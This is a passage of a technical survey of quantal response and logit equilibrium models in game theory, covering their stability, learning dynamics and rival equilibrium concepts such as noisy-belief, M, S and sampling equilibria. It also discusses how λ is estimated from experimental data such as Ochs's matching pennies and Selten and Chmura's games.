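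With h = 0, J = 1 and λ = 1.5, the curve is above the diagonal between 0 and 0.859 and below it from there to 1. A town that starts above 0 moves to 0.859, and one that starts below 0 moves to −0.859, so both outer solutions are stable. The solution at 0 is unstable, so an evenly split town stays that way only until chance tips it. If each commuter reconsiders once a month on average, a town with 55% cyclists reaches 90% in about seven and a half months. When J is negative and commuters revise one at a time, the town settles at its single solution instead of alternating.

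With h = 0.1 the unstable solution is −0.324, which corresponds to 34% cycling. A town that starts with 38% cyclists ends with 95%, but one that starts with 30% ends with 12%, even though everyone would rather cycle if the others were evenly split.

Temporary changes can have permanent effects for the same reason. Suppose a town at −0.859 (7% cycling) starts to subsidise cycling, which raises h. At h = 0.1 the share is still only 12%. When h passes 0.138, the lower solution disappears at a share of 21%, and the town moves to 96%. If the subsidy then ends, the share falls only to 93%.

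In *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, Cianfanelli and Como (2023) study logit dynamics with any number of options and populations. They prove that if λ is small enough, a single logit equilibrium attracts the population from every starting point, and that if λ is large enough, there is a stable logit equilibrium near each strict Nash equilibrium. A game with several strict equilibria must therefore go from one stable logit equilibrium to several as λ increases. They also identify games in which a single equilibrium attracts the population from every starting point at every λ. In these games, an option's payoff falls as more people use it, as on a road network made of successive stretches with parallel routes. The result holds even if groups of drivers differ in how much they mind delay.

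On a network, unstable solutions can also occur away from the middle of the graph. The divided solution for five agents on a line is unstable when it first appears at λ = √2, because a small lean by the middle agent spreads to the others until the whole line agrees. Above λ ≈ 2.5, the agents at the ends are too firmly settled for this to happen, and the line can stay divided.

### The long run in a finite population

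The equation for dm/dt leaves out chance, which can eventually move any finite population from one stable solution to another. Let S be the sum of all N choices, each +1 or −1. Blume and Durlauf work out how often, in the very long run, the one-at-a-time process is in each state. The probability of S is proportional to

(number of ways to get S) × exp(λ(hS + JS²/(2(N − 1))))

For large N, this is approximately exp(N × V(m)), where V(m) = λ(hm + Jm²/2) + H(m) and H(m) is again the entropy of the two shares. The slope of V is zero exactly where the consistency condition holds. The stable solutions are local maxima of V, and the unstable one is the local minimum between them.

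If h is 0, the peaks are equally high and the population divides its time evenly between them. Otherwise the peak with the same sign as h is higher. Because V is multiplied by N, even a small difference in height makes a large population much more likely to be at the higher peak. With h = 0.1, J = 1 and λ = 1.5, a town of 100 commuters is more than 10¹¹ times as likely to be at the cycling peak as at the driving peak.

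The time a town takes to reach its long-run distribution depends on its size. In a town of 100 that starts out driving, the state at the tipping point is about a tenth as likely as the state at the driving peak, so chance soon moves the town past the tipping point. In a town of 10,000 the ratio is about 1 to 10⁷¹, and the town will keep driving for as long as anyone could observe it. The long-run distribution is therefore a reasonable forecast for a small group, but for a city the starting point matters far more.

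As λ grows, the long-run distribution concentrates on the state in which everyone makes the choice that h favours. Economists call such a state stochastically stable. Blume and Durlauf report that the same state is stochastically stable if agents best-respond except for a small, fixed probability of error, provided that everyone interacts with everyone. The stochastically stable state may differ when agents respond only to neighbours.

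### Learning from the record of past play

The commuters in these models react to the current average. In stochastic fictitious play, players instead expect their opponents to choose each action as often as they have in the past. They respond to these expectations subject to random payoff shocks, which gives the logit rule if the shocks are Gumbel. After t rounds, one more round changes the past frequencies by only about 1/t, so expectations move toward current behaviour more and more slowly. If expectations converge, they match the frequencies that players produce, and the consistency condition holds.

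In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) use the differential equation for this process's expected motion to prove that the process converges in four classes of games. These include zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and potential games, in which a single function records every player's gain from switching, as V does for the commuters (apart from the entropy term). According to *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Fudenberg and Kreps had already shown in 1993 that play converges in games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

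Changing only the payoff for a tie in rock-paper-scissors can stop play from converging. If a win gives 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game is zero-sum and play converges to an equal split among the three options at every λ. Cianfanelli and Como change the payoff for a tie to 2. The equal split still satisfies the consistency condition at every λ, because all three options have the same expected payoff against it. At λ = 1 the population still converges to the equal split, but above λ = 1.5 the split is unstable. At λ = 2 Cianfanelli and Como observe a cycle in which the population moves from one option to the next without settling. At λ = 5 the population ends up almost entirely on one option, and which one depends on where it started.

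A population that learns from a shared record of past play follows the same paths, with the logarithm of the number of rounds in place of time. On the cycle, each lap takes many times as many rounds as the one before. The record then almost never matches current behaviour, although everyone keeps updating it and responds to it exactly as the logit rule prescribes. Showing that a consistent expectation exists, or even that it is the only one in some region, doesn't show that learning leads to it.

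### When people see each other's choices

A Gibbs equilibrium is the joint distribution in which each agent responds by logit to the others' actual choices, so it requires no expectations. Two people cannot each react to the other's finished decision, but Blume and Durlauf show that for identical agents the Gibbs equilibrium is the long-run distribution of a process in which agents revise their choices one at a time.

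Suppose two agents have h = 0, J = 1 and λ = 1.5. An agent who sees the other's choice matches it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)) = 0.953. Since neither option is better in itself, they agree on +1 as often as on −1, and each has a mean choice of 0. If they cannot see each other's choices and rely on expectations, a consistent expectation m satisfies m = tanh(1.5m). Their choices are then independent, so they agree with probability (1 + m²)/2.

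| | Mean choice of each agent | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Gibbs equilibrium** | 0 | 0.953 |
| **Outer logit equilibria** | 0.859 or −0.859 | 0.869 |
| **Middle logit equilibrium** | 0 | 0.500 |

None of the logit equilibria reproduces the Gibbs result, because a pair whose choices are independent cannot have a mean of 0 and also agree frequently. Pooling many pairs could produce a similar result if some pairs were at 0.859 and others at −0.859, but the agreement rate would still not exceed 0.869.

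The gap widens when each agent responds to only a few others. Konno and Ioannides, in *The Exact Solution of Spatial Logit Response Games*, solve the Gibbs case exactly for a large number of agents on a circle, each responding to two neighbours. The joint distribution is unique at every λ, but the condition on expectations can have three solutions. Suppose again that h = 0 and λ = 1.5, and that agents respond to the average of their neighbours with J = 1. Neighbours then agree 82% of the time, but agents ten places apart agree barely more often than they would by chance. The circle as a whole is evenly split, with stretches of cyclists and stretches of drivers. The consistency condition also allows an even split, but that solution is unstable, and in the stable solutions 93% of the circle makes the same choice.

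In a large population where everyone responds to everyone, the Gibbs distribution and the logit equilibria nearly agree. When h = 0, the Gibbs distribution still has a mean of 0, but almost all of its probability is close to 0.859 and −0.859, so a single town will almost always be near one of the outer logit equilibria.

### When a Gibbs equilibrium does not exist

A joint distribution can satisfy every agent's response rule only if the rules are compatible. With two agents, we can check this by taking the odds that agent 1 chooses +1 when agent 2 has chosen +1 and dividing them by the same odds when agent 2 has chosen −1. In any joint distribution, this ratio stays the same if the agents swap roles. Under the logit rule it is exp(4λ₁J₁₂) for agent 1 and exp(4λ₂J₂₁) for agent 2, where J₁₂ is the influence of agent 2 on agent 1. If J is 1 in both directions but λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, the ratios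 are about 55 and 2,981, so no joint distribution fits both rules.

For any number of agents, Blume and Durlauf require that λᵢJᵢⱼ = λⱼJⱼᵢ for every pair. This condition fails for the three people on a line described earlier, because the person in the middle averages two neighbours and so gives each half the weight they give in return. It holds on any network if people add their neighbours' influences instead of averaging them. It always fails when one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ, as in matching pennies. Blume and Durlauf conclude that Gibbs equilibrium is not a particularly useful concept, because it requires agents to be so similar.

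When no Gibbs equilibrium exists, the process in which agents revise one at a time still has a long-run distribution. Hofbauer and Sandholm note in a later paper that noise makes this distribution unique. Of the two agents, the one with λ = 1 matches the other with probability 0.881 when it revises, and the one with λ = 2 does so with probability 0.982. If they revise equally often, they agree 93.1% of the time. This differs from both agents' own rates, so an observer who recorded only how often they agreed, and not who had moved last, would not recover either agent's precision.

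## Equilibrium models that weaken the condition

Even in a stable population with a long record of play, people's expectations would only come close to meeting the consistency condition. Game theorists have therefore proposed equilibrium models that tolerate some errors in expectations, and one that lets agents' choices depend on each other. (Other extensions of QRE leave the condition alone. In the model of Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, for example, players still anticipate one another correctly but are optimistic about how the random shocks to their own options move together.)

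### Wrong beliefs about other people's precision

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, give each agent their own λ and their own belief about how λ varies among the others. They call the general version subjective heterogeneous QRE. In equilibrium everyone knows how a person with any given λ behaves, but people may disagree about how common each λ is. Each agent averages the behaviour of people with different λ's, weighted by how common they believe each λ to be, and responds to the average by the logit rule. The Row who mistook a Column with λ = 1 for one with λ = 5 fits this description.

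If opinions can be anything, the model rules out very little. In matching pennies with a prize of 9, suppose both players have λ = 1. Row believes that Column is extremely precise and that Column expects Up. Row therefore expects Right almost every time, which makes Down better by 1, and plays Up with probability 0.27. Column believes that Row is very precise and that Row thinks Column chooses at random. Column therefore expects Up almost every time and plays Left with probability 0.27. No regular QRE can produce this pair of probabilities, because Row plays Up at least half the time in all of them.

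Rogers and colleagues restrict opinions in two ways. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone is right about the distribution of λ, so expectations again equal average behaviour. In truncated QRE, agents cannot imagine anyone whose λ is above some limit, which rises with their own λ, but they have the proportions right below it. Both versions have an equilibrium in every finite game. Rogers and colleagues defend truncation partly by citing evidence that people overrate their own skill. They also argue that someone who could work out what more precise players do would generally want to copy them.

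When the limit is below an agent's own λ, the model can be solved without finding a fixed point. The least precise agents choose at random, the next group responds to them, and so on upwards. Suppose that λ takes only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and that agents imagine only people with lower values than their own. As γ grows, agents with λ above 0 become best responders, and the model approaches the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, in which level-0 agents choose at random and an agent at level k best-responds to levels 0 to k − 1 in their true proportions. Rogers and colleagues prove that in almost every finite game the truncated model's choice probabilities come arbitrarily close to those of the cognitive hierarchy model if γ is large enough.

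In the game with a prize of 9, suppose that levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, which puts 22% of agents at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. Every Row above level 0 plays Up. A level-1 Column expects Up half the time, so it is indifferent and plays Left and Right equally often, while Columns at higher levels play Right. Overall, Up has probability 0.888 and Left 0.279. In the logit equilibrium at λ = 1, these probabilities are 0.894 and 0.313, so choices in this game would barely distinguish the two models. Data on expectations would distinguish them better, because Rows at levels 1 and 2 expect Left half the time, whereas Rows in the logit equilibrium expect it with probability 0.313.

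In other games, choices alone distinguish the models. Rogers and colleagues ran a game adapted from one by Stahl and Wilson. Both players have the same three options, and the table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | 59 | 51 |
| **B** | 91 | 27 | 51 |
| **C** | 51 | 43 | 53 |

The best response to random play is B, the best response to B is A, and the best response to A is B again. This chain never reaches C, although both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium. Cognitive hierarchy agents respond to mixtures of lower levels, but this helps only a little because a level-2 agent picks C only if between 31% and 35% of the agents below it are at level 1. Participants chose C 63% of the time. The logit equilibrium with the best-fitting λ predicts 64%, while the best-fitting cognitive hierarchy puts everyone at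 level 0 and predicts 33%.

The result reverses in a version of matching pennies in which Row's Down and Column's Right each appear twice on the list of options. Logit responders give extra weight to an option that appears twice, as with the café with two doors. In the cognitive hierarchy, only level-0 agents give it extra weight directly. Participants in the role of Row played Up 78% of the time. The fitted cognitive hierarchy predicts 73%, and the fitted logit equilibrium predicts 51%.

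### Random beliefs and exact choices

Logit equilibrium puts all the noise into choices and none into expectations. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, does the opposite. In a noisy belief equilibrium, each player draws a belief at random and best-responds to it. The beliefs must satisfy two main conditions:

- **Unbiasedness:** a player's belief about the probability of an option is as likely to be too high as too low.
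- **Responsiveness:** if the other player chooses an option more often, the whole distribution of beliefs about that option shifts upwards.

Beliefs must also be exactly right about an option that the other player always or never chooses. In equilibrium, these beliefs are centred on the choice probabilities they produce. Friedman proves that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game.

A simple way to generate such beliefs is to add a normally distributed error to the log odds of the true probability. Friedman's parametric version also uses log odds. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 in the game with a prize of 9, Row plays Up with probability 0.724 and Column plays Left with probability 0.168 in equilibrium. Column's beliefs about Up are centred on 0.724, but 16.8% of them fall below one half, and Left is the best response to those beliefs. Friedman's Column therefore plays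 Left only when Left looks better, whereas a logit Column sometimes plays Left despite knowing that Right is better.

Noisy beliefs and regular QRE can't be told apart from choices in a single game of matching pennies. Friedman proves that the conditions on beliefs allow exactly the same pairs of choice probabilities as regular QRE. With a prize of 4, for example, both allow 15% of possible pairs. If beliefs must also be right on average, the share falls below 10%. Noisy beliefs produce the own-payoff effect too, because a larger prize for Row lowers the probability of Left at which Up becomes worthwhile, and Row's belief then exceeds it more often.

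The models respond differently to the scale of payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 10 leaves best responses unchanged, so a noisy belief equilibrium stays at 0.724 and 0.168. A logit equilibrium with λ = 1 moves from 0.894 and 0.313 to 0.607 and 0.104, as if λ had risen to 10. Friedman shows that every regular QRE has some problem of this kind. Suppose that adding a constant to both payoffs does not affect a noise rule for two options. The choice probability then depends only on the payoff difference d. If scale does not affect the rule either, the probability must be the same at d, d/10, d/100 and so on. Because the rule is continuous, this probability must equal the one at a difference of zero, so the rule always chooses each option with probability one half. Scale does not affect Luce's ratio rule, but adding a constant changes its predictions.

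It is less clear whether people ignore scale. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey found no effect of scale in matching pennies, but other researchers found one in games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other may refuse. Friedman accepts that perfect invariance may be too extreme.

The noisy-belief model also rules out choices that logit equilibrium allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, informing is better whatever a player believes, so the model predicts that everyone informs, while regular QRE allows any probability of informing between one half and one. A single participant who stays quiet refutes the basic model, so Friedman adds a small chance of choosing at random.

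Friedman proposes an experiment based on this difference. The game is matching pennies with a prize of 4, plus a third option for each player. Column's third option always pays −1. Row's pays Z if Column uses its third option and −1 otherwise. Under noisy beliefs, Column never uses its third option and Row never expects it to, so Row's third option has probability zero at every Z. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, that probability is 0.07 when Z = 1 and 0.42 when Z = 20.

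When a player is certain to choose an action, beliefs about that choice contain no noise, so every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is also a noisy belief equilibrium. Both friends always going to the park is therefore still an equilibrium, however noisy beliefs are. By contrast, in the only logit equilibrium at λ = 2, they go to the café 98% of the time.

### Beliefs that are wrong but harmless

Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, ask only for the right ranking. Their equilibrium consists of a set of choice distributions and a set of beliefs that meet two requirements:

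1. Options with higher expected payoffs, given the agent's beliefs, have higher choice probabilities.
2. The agent's beliefs rank the options by expected payoff in the same order as the others' actual choices do.

Beliefs that meet the second requirement are consequentially unbiased. They may be wrong and may differ between agents, but correcting them would not change how an agent ranks the options.

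In matching pennies with a prize of 9, the only M equilibrium allows the same region of choices as regular QRE, with Up above 0.5 and Left between 0.1 and 0.5, but it allows a much wider range of beliefs. If Column plays Left 31% of the time and Row expects it 90% of the time, Row still correctly ranks Up above Down, and so is consequentially unbiased. Logit equilibrium would rule out that belief.

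Goeree and Louis argue that correct expectations are a stronger requirement under a noise rule than under best response. In one of their examples, Down is better for Row by 3 if Column plays Left and by 1 if Column plays Right. Right is better for Column by 1 if Row plays Up and by 3 if Row plays Down. Best responders play Down and Right whatever they expect, so they play the Nash equilibrium even if their beliefs are wrong. Under the logit rule, any change in beliefs changes the choice probabilities. In the logit equilibrium at λ = 1, Row expects Left with probability 0.075 and plays Up with probability 0.24. If Row instead expects Left with probability 0.2, the probability of Up falls to 0.20 and play is no longer in equilibrium, even though Row still prefers Down.

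M equilibrium has no parameters to estimate, but its predictions can be very loose. If one option pays $10 and the other nothing, it allows any probability above one half for the $10 option, although almost everyone would take the money. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) adds a parameter ε between 0 and 1. Every option that is not the best must have a probability below ε times that of the most frequent choice, so a smaller ε gives a sharper prediction. The paper also relaxes the condition on beliefs, which now have to imply the same best option as the others' actual choices but can imply the wrong order for the remaining options.

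One of their games shows why the second change matters. The table again shows the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Y** | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Participants chose B 88% of the time. No logit equilibrium, at any λ, has B as the most frequent choice. If B were the most frequent choice, agents would choose B more often than R, so Y would pay more than R and be chosen more often than R. But then Y would also pay more than B, and B could not be the most frequent choice. This argument uses only the ranking of payoffs, so no regular QRE or M equilibrium has B as the most frequent choice either. S equilibrium allows agents to choose mostly B, provided that they choose R slightly more often than Y and expect this. B is then the best option, and S equilibrium does not require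 agents to choose Y more often than R, even though Y pays more.

Requiring the full ranking can also make M equilibrium too narrow. In another of the games, choices and payoffs can be ranked in the same order only if all three options are equally likely. Every regular QRE and M equilibrium therefore predict one third for each option, but participants chose them 14%, 38% and 48% of the time. S equilibrium has three separate sets of predictions in this game, one for each option that could be the best.

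### Expectations from a few observations

Friedman's conditions don't specify the source of the noise in beliefs. In Osawa's sampling logit equilibrium, it comes from limited observation. Each agent in a large population sees the choices of k people drawn at random, treats the shares in that sample as the shares in the population, and responds by the logit rule. In equilibrium, the resulting choices have the same shares as the population the agents sampled. Such an equilibrium exists for every k and every λ. The Column players who remembered only the last game were sampling with k = 1 and best-responding to that sample.

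Suppose that a large population plays the friends' game, that a third of the people are in the park, and that λ = 2. Someone who knows the true share goes to the park with probability 0.119, as before. Sampling raises this probability, even though the samples are right on average:

| People observed | Probability of going to the park |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.175 |
| 20 | 0.135 |
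| Everyone | 0.119 |

The reason is that the logit rule is curved. An agent who underestimates the café's advantage becomes much more likely to go to the park, while one who overestimates it by the same amount becomes only slightly less likely, because the probability was already low. Osawa calls this effect the variance premium. For large samples, the probability of option i is approximately

Pᵢ × (1 + vᵢ − v̄), where vᵢ = (λ²/2) × the variance of option i's estimated relative payoff

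Here Pᵢ is the ordinary logit probability, the relative payoff is the option's payoff minus the average payoff, and v̄ is the average of the vᵢ, with both averages weighted by the logit probabilities. For the park at k = 20, vᵢ − v̄ is 0.134, which raises the park's probability from 0.119 to 0.135. In a choice between two options, the premium always favours the worse one. An observer who assumed correct expectations would underestimate how precise people are.

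A second distortion arises if payoffs are not proportional to shares. Suppose an option pays the square of the share choosing it, and the true share is one half. The payoff is 0.25, but agents who each see two people estimate it as 0.375 on average. Osawa calls the difference the curvature premium. It is zero in games like the friends' game, where people meet one opponent at random.

Both premiums shrink in proportion to 1/k, so for any fixed precision λ the model approaches logit equilibrium as the sample size k grows. The approximation requires k to be much larger than λ², which means hundreds of observations at λ = 10. If λ instead grows in proportion to √k, neither kind of noise becomes negligible relative to the other.

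At λ = 5 the friends' game has three logit equilibria, but when each person observes only one other (k = 1) it has a single equilibrium, in which 99.3% of people go to the café. Someone who has just seen a person in the café goes to the park with probability 0.00005, while someone who has just seen a person in the park goes to the café with probability 0.0067. Moves towards the café are about 150 times as likely, so nearly everyone ends up at the café. Osawa proves that with k = 1 every game played by a single large population has one equilibrium, and that the population converges to it from any starting point. This is because the rule averages the responses to each option, using the current shares as weights. It therefore works like a random process that moves between options with fixed positive probabilities, which has only one long-run distribution.

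For sample sizes up to k = 3, the friends' game has a single equilibrium at every λ. Suppose λ is very large and only a small share x of people go to the café. With k = 3, a share of about 3x of the samples contain one person from the café. The two places look equally good to the agents who draw these samples, so half of them go to the café, and the share there grows to about 1.5x. With k = 4, one person out of four is not enough to make the café look as good as the park, and the share of samples with two or more is only about 6x². Almost everyone then stays in the park, which makes a second stable equilibrium possible.

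Osawa also cites experimental comparisons in which models with sampling often fit play better than QRE.

### Choices that are not independent

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) changes a different assumption of the logit equilibrium, that agents choose independently and so one player's choice carries no information about another's. It starts from Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which predicts a joint distribution of choices. A mediator, which in the standard example is a traffic light, draws a combination of choices from this distribution and privately recommends to each player their part. The distribution is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

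In a correlated QRE, players may be able to gain by disobeying a recommendation. For each player and recommendation, a slack limits the gain the player forgoes by obeying, multiplied by the probability of receiving that recommendation. Usually many joint distributions respect these limits, and the correlated QRE is the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. Zhao and colleagues prove that exactly one such distribution exists for every set of slacks.

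When all the slacks are zero in the friends' game, both friends are at the café with probability 0.26, both are in the park with probability 0.37, and they are in different places with probability 0.37. They meet 63% of the time, compared with 51% if each friend went to each place just as often but chose independently. If every slack is 0.25 or more, the limits have no effect, and all four combinations have probability 0.25.

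Larger slacks can only spread the prediction out further, so no choice of slacks can produce a result as concentrated as the logit equilibrium at λ = 2, where both friends are at the café 96% of the time. The same limitation appears in the data of Zhao and colleagues. In one game, some pairs of AI models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family put 98–99% of their play on the only pure Nash equilibrium, and logit equilibrium fits those pairs better.

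Zhao and colleagues propose correlated QRE for interactions between humans and AI systems. They collected 201,600 decisions from six GPT-5 models in twelve games that Selten and Chmura had run with human participants. Correlated QRE fits better than logit equilibrium when humans play humans, and slightly better when AI models play each other. For humans against AI, logit equilibrium fits about 11% better, but no human played an AI in these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues instead multiplied the human choice frequencies by the AI ones, which makes the two sides' choices independent and leaves no correlation to explain.

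The better fit to human play is also weak evidence for the model. For each game with two players and two options, the full version fits four slacks to a joint distribution that has only three free probabilities, while logit equilibrium fits a single λ. Correlation in pooled data may also come from the pooling, because combining groups that have settled into different habits makes the players' choices look correlated.

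### How much each model rules out

The table compares some of these models using the game with a prize of 9. It shows the share of all possible pairs of choice probabilities that each model allows, and the share of pairs of expectations.

| Model | Choices allowed | Expectations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Logit equilibrium, λ known** | one pair | one pair |
| **Logit equilibrium, λ unknown** | a curve | the same curve |
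| **Noisy belief equilibrium, conditions only** | 20% | random, centred on actual choices |
| **M equilibrium** | 20% | 45% |
| **S equilibrium, ε = 0.5** | 8% | 45% |
| **S equilibrium, ε = 0.2** | 1% | 45% |

The logit equilibrium at λ = 1 lies inside the S equilibrium set for ε = 0.5 but outside the one for ε = 0.2, because Column plays Left too often.

The other models make precise predictions once their parameters are known, but they have more parameters. Sampling logit equilibrium adds only the sample size k, and when k is small its predictions are sometimes more precise than those of logit equilibrium because it has fewer solutions. Truncated QRE requires a distribution of λ and a limit on what each agent can imagine. The cognitive hierarchy model reduces these to a single average level. Correlated QRE always has a single solution, but its number of slacks grows with the number of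 options.

Goeree and García-Pola argue that such comparisons make models with precise predictions look better than they are. Researchers usually choose the noise rule or the distribution of levels after seeing the data, so the model's real prediction is the set of all results that some version of it could have matched. S equilibrium makes the size of that set explicit. In their experiments, sets that covered 5% of the possible choices contained 58% of the observed choices.

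The weaker models loosen predictions about expectations much more than predictions about choices. Suppose Row plays Up 89% of the time and Column plays Left 31% of the time, while Column expects Up only 60% of the time. The choices fit a logit equilibrium with λ = 1 almost perfectly, but Column's expectation contradicts it. M equilibrium allows both, because Right is still the better option for Column. Noisy belief equilibrium allows a single report of 60%, but not an average expectation that stays at 60%. To separate the models in a game like this, an experimenter has to ask participants what they expect. Friedman and Ward (2025) did this in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* and concluded that noise in beliefs mattered as much as noise in choices.

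## Experiments that record only choices

Most experiments on quantal response equilibrium record participants' choices but not their expectations. The researcher instead applies the consistency condition, assuming that participants expect the same choice probabilities that the fitted model predicts for them.

### Estimating λ

The experimenter sets the payoffs, so λ is the only unknown in a logit equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey estimate it by maximum likelihood. For a given λ, the researcher solves the consistency condition to get a predicted probability for every option. The researcher then multiplies the logarithm of each probability by the number of times participants chose that option and adds up the results. This sum is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the predictions are closer to the data. The estimate is the λ with the highest log-likelihood.

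If the game has several logit equilibria at some values of λ, the researcher has to search all of them. Bland and Turocy (2024) point out in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that many researchers follow only the path that starts from uniform play at λ = 0.

The search for the best-fitting λ includes the limit of infinite λ. When the game has a single Nash equilibrium, the logit model reaches it in that limit, so the model can never fit worse than Nash. A better fit than Nash is therefore weak evidence for the logit model unless the margin is large or the model also predicts something it was not fitted to.

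### Ochs's matching pennies

One of McKelvey and Palfrey's data sets comes from an experiment that Ochs published in 1995. The game is matching pennies, but Row's prize at (Up, Left) is 4 instead of 9, so in the Nash equilibrium Row plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.2.

The two roles had different exchange rates, so McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs into 1982 cents. Row's wins became 1.114 and 0.279 cents, and each of Column's wins became 1.114 cents. They then estimated one λ, shared by both roles, for each of four blocks of periods. The table shows Bland and Turocy's replication, which matches the original estimates.

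| Periods | Up, observed | Up, logit | Left, observed | Left, logit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.615 | 0.366 | 0.383 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 | ∞ |

In the first three blocks Row plays Up more than half the time, as the own-payoff effect predicts, and Column plays Left far more than 20% of the time. The logit prediction is almost exact for periods 33–48. In periods 1–16 Nash equilibrium fits worse than coin tossing. Its average log-likelihood per pair of choices, one by each player, is −1.424, compared with −1.386 for coin tossing and −1.365 for the logit equilibrium.

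The model fits the first block well, but the expectation it assigns to Column doesn't match Row's behaviour. Participants in the role of Row played Up 52.7% of the time, which made Right worth only 0.06 cents more than Left to Column. Column still chose Right 63% of the time. A logit responder who knew the true frequency of Up would need a λ of about 9 to choose Right that often. Up was worth 0.23 cents more than Down to Row, so Row's slight preference for Up implies a λ of about 0.5. The fitted model accounts for both roles' choices with λ = 1.85 by assuming that Column expected Up 61.5% of the time, rather than the actual 52.7%. At 61.5%, Right is worth 0.26 cents more than Left.

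We can repeat the calculation for the other blocks, taking the observed frequencies as each side's expectations and working out the λ that explains its choices:

| Periods | Row's λ | Column's λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 17–32 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 33–48 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 49–52 | negative | negative |

The two sides' choices imply roughly the same λ and correct expectations about each other only in periods 33–48. This is what one would hope to see if people learn the frequencies from experience.

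In the last block, McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of λ is infinite, which would normally mean perfect best responses. Yet Row chose Up less than half the time when it was the better option, and Column chose Left only 28.5% of the time when it was the better option. Every logit equilibrium of this game has Up at 0.5 or above, so the closest available fit to these choices is the Nash equilibrium. The block has only four periods, so the behaviour itself may not mean much, but an estimate of λ = ∞ can't be read as evidence of precise play without checking the frequencies.

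### Estimating λ without the fixed point

In 2005, Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed a way to estimate λ without solving for the equilibrium, which becomes slow in large games. If participants are in a logit equilibrium, their expectations are correct, so the observed choice frequencies approximate what they expect. The researcher can calculate each option's expected payoff from these frequencies and then find the λ that best explains the choices, as if each participant faced an ordinary decision problem.

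When the data lie exactly on the logit curve, both methods give the same answer. Otherwise they can differ a great deal. For Ochs's four blocks, Bland and Turocy obtain 1.01, 1.52, 3.34 and 0 with the payoff method. In the last block, the payoff method therefore implies complete randomness, while the other method implies perfect precision from the same data. Zero is the more natural summary of two groups that lean towards the worse option, although it misses that Column was not choosing at random.

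A small experiment gives an imprecise estimate of λ even when the model is true. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, simulated players in the logit equilibrium of Ochs's game at λ = 1.5, with 50 choices per role in each of 100 simulations. The estimates that imposed the fixed point averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. The payoff method's estimates averaged 1.35 and were the lower of the two in 86 simulations.

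### Logit equilibrium against its rivals

A model that beats Nash may still lose to other models. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*, compared five concepts on twelve games with two options per player, in which the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. They ran 108 separate groups. Each had four participants in each role, who met at random and anonymously for 200 periods. Besides Nash and logit equilibrium, the comparison included:

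- Action-sampling equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to a small sample of the other side's choices. It is close to Osawa's sampling model, but without the logit noise.
- Payoff-sampling equilibrium, in which each player samples the payoffs of both options and takes the one that did better.
- Impulse balance equilibrium, in which players don't optimise at all. A player who would have earned more from the other option feels an impulse to switch, with losses counting double, and the expected impulses in the two directions balance.

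In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, Selten and Chmura originally ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, logit equilibrium and Nash. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found errors in the calculations and published a comment on the paper. After correcting the errors, they concluded that Nash clearly fits worst and the other four fit about equally well.

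In their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the whole conclusion. With a different statistical test, all four alternatives still beat Nash, but both sampling models did significantly better than logit equilibrium over all the games. None of the comparisons with the other alternatives favoured logit equilibrium. The differences are small, and "about equally well" is a reasonable summary. But the result that held up throughout the exchange is that Nash predicts mixed play poorly, which is a much weaker claim than that people satisfy the consistency condition. In two of the models that did at least as well as logit equilibrium, players respond to small and often unrepresentative samples, so their expectations are usually wrong.

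The first game in the series resembles Ochs's first block. Row's payoffs are 10 at (Up, Left), 0 at (Up, Right), 9 at (Down, Left) and 10 at (Down, Right). Column's are 8, 18, 9 and 8 in the same order. The frequencies were as follows:

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| **Observed** | 0.079 | 0.690 |
| **Logit equilibrium, λ = 1.23** | 0.038 | 0.671 |

The logit equilibrium fits Column's behaviour, which Nash equilibrium predicts poorly, but it assumes that Column expects Up only half as often as Row actually played it. Given how often Row actually played Up, Left was worth just 0.13 more than Right, and a Column with λ = 1.23 would have played Left 54% of the time, not 69%.

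Brunner and colleagues also argued that impulse balance succeeds because it gives losses double weight, since the other models outperformed it once they included loss aversion too. Selten and colleagues replied that this holds for the one game in question, which came from an earlier experiment. In their own data, loss aversion made Nash and both sampling models fit significantly worse.

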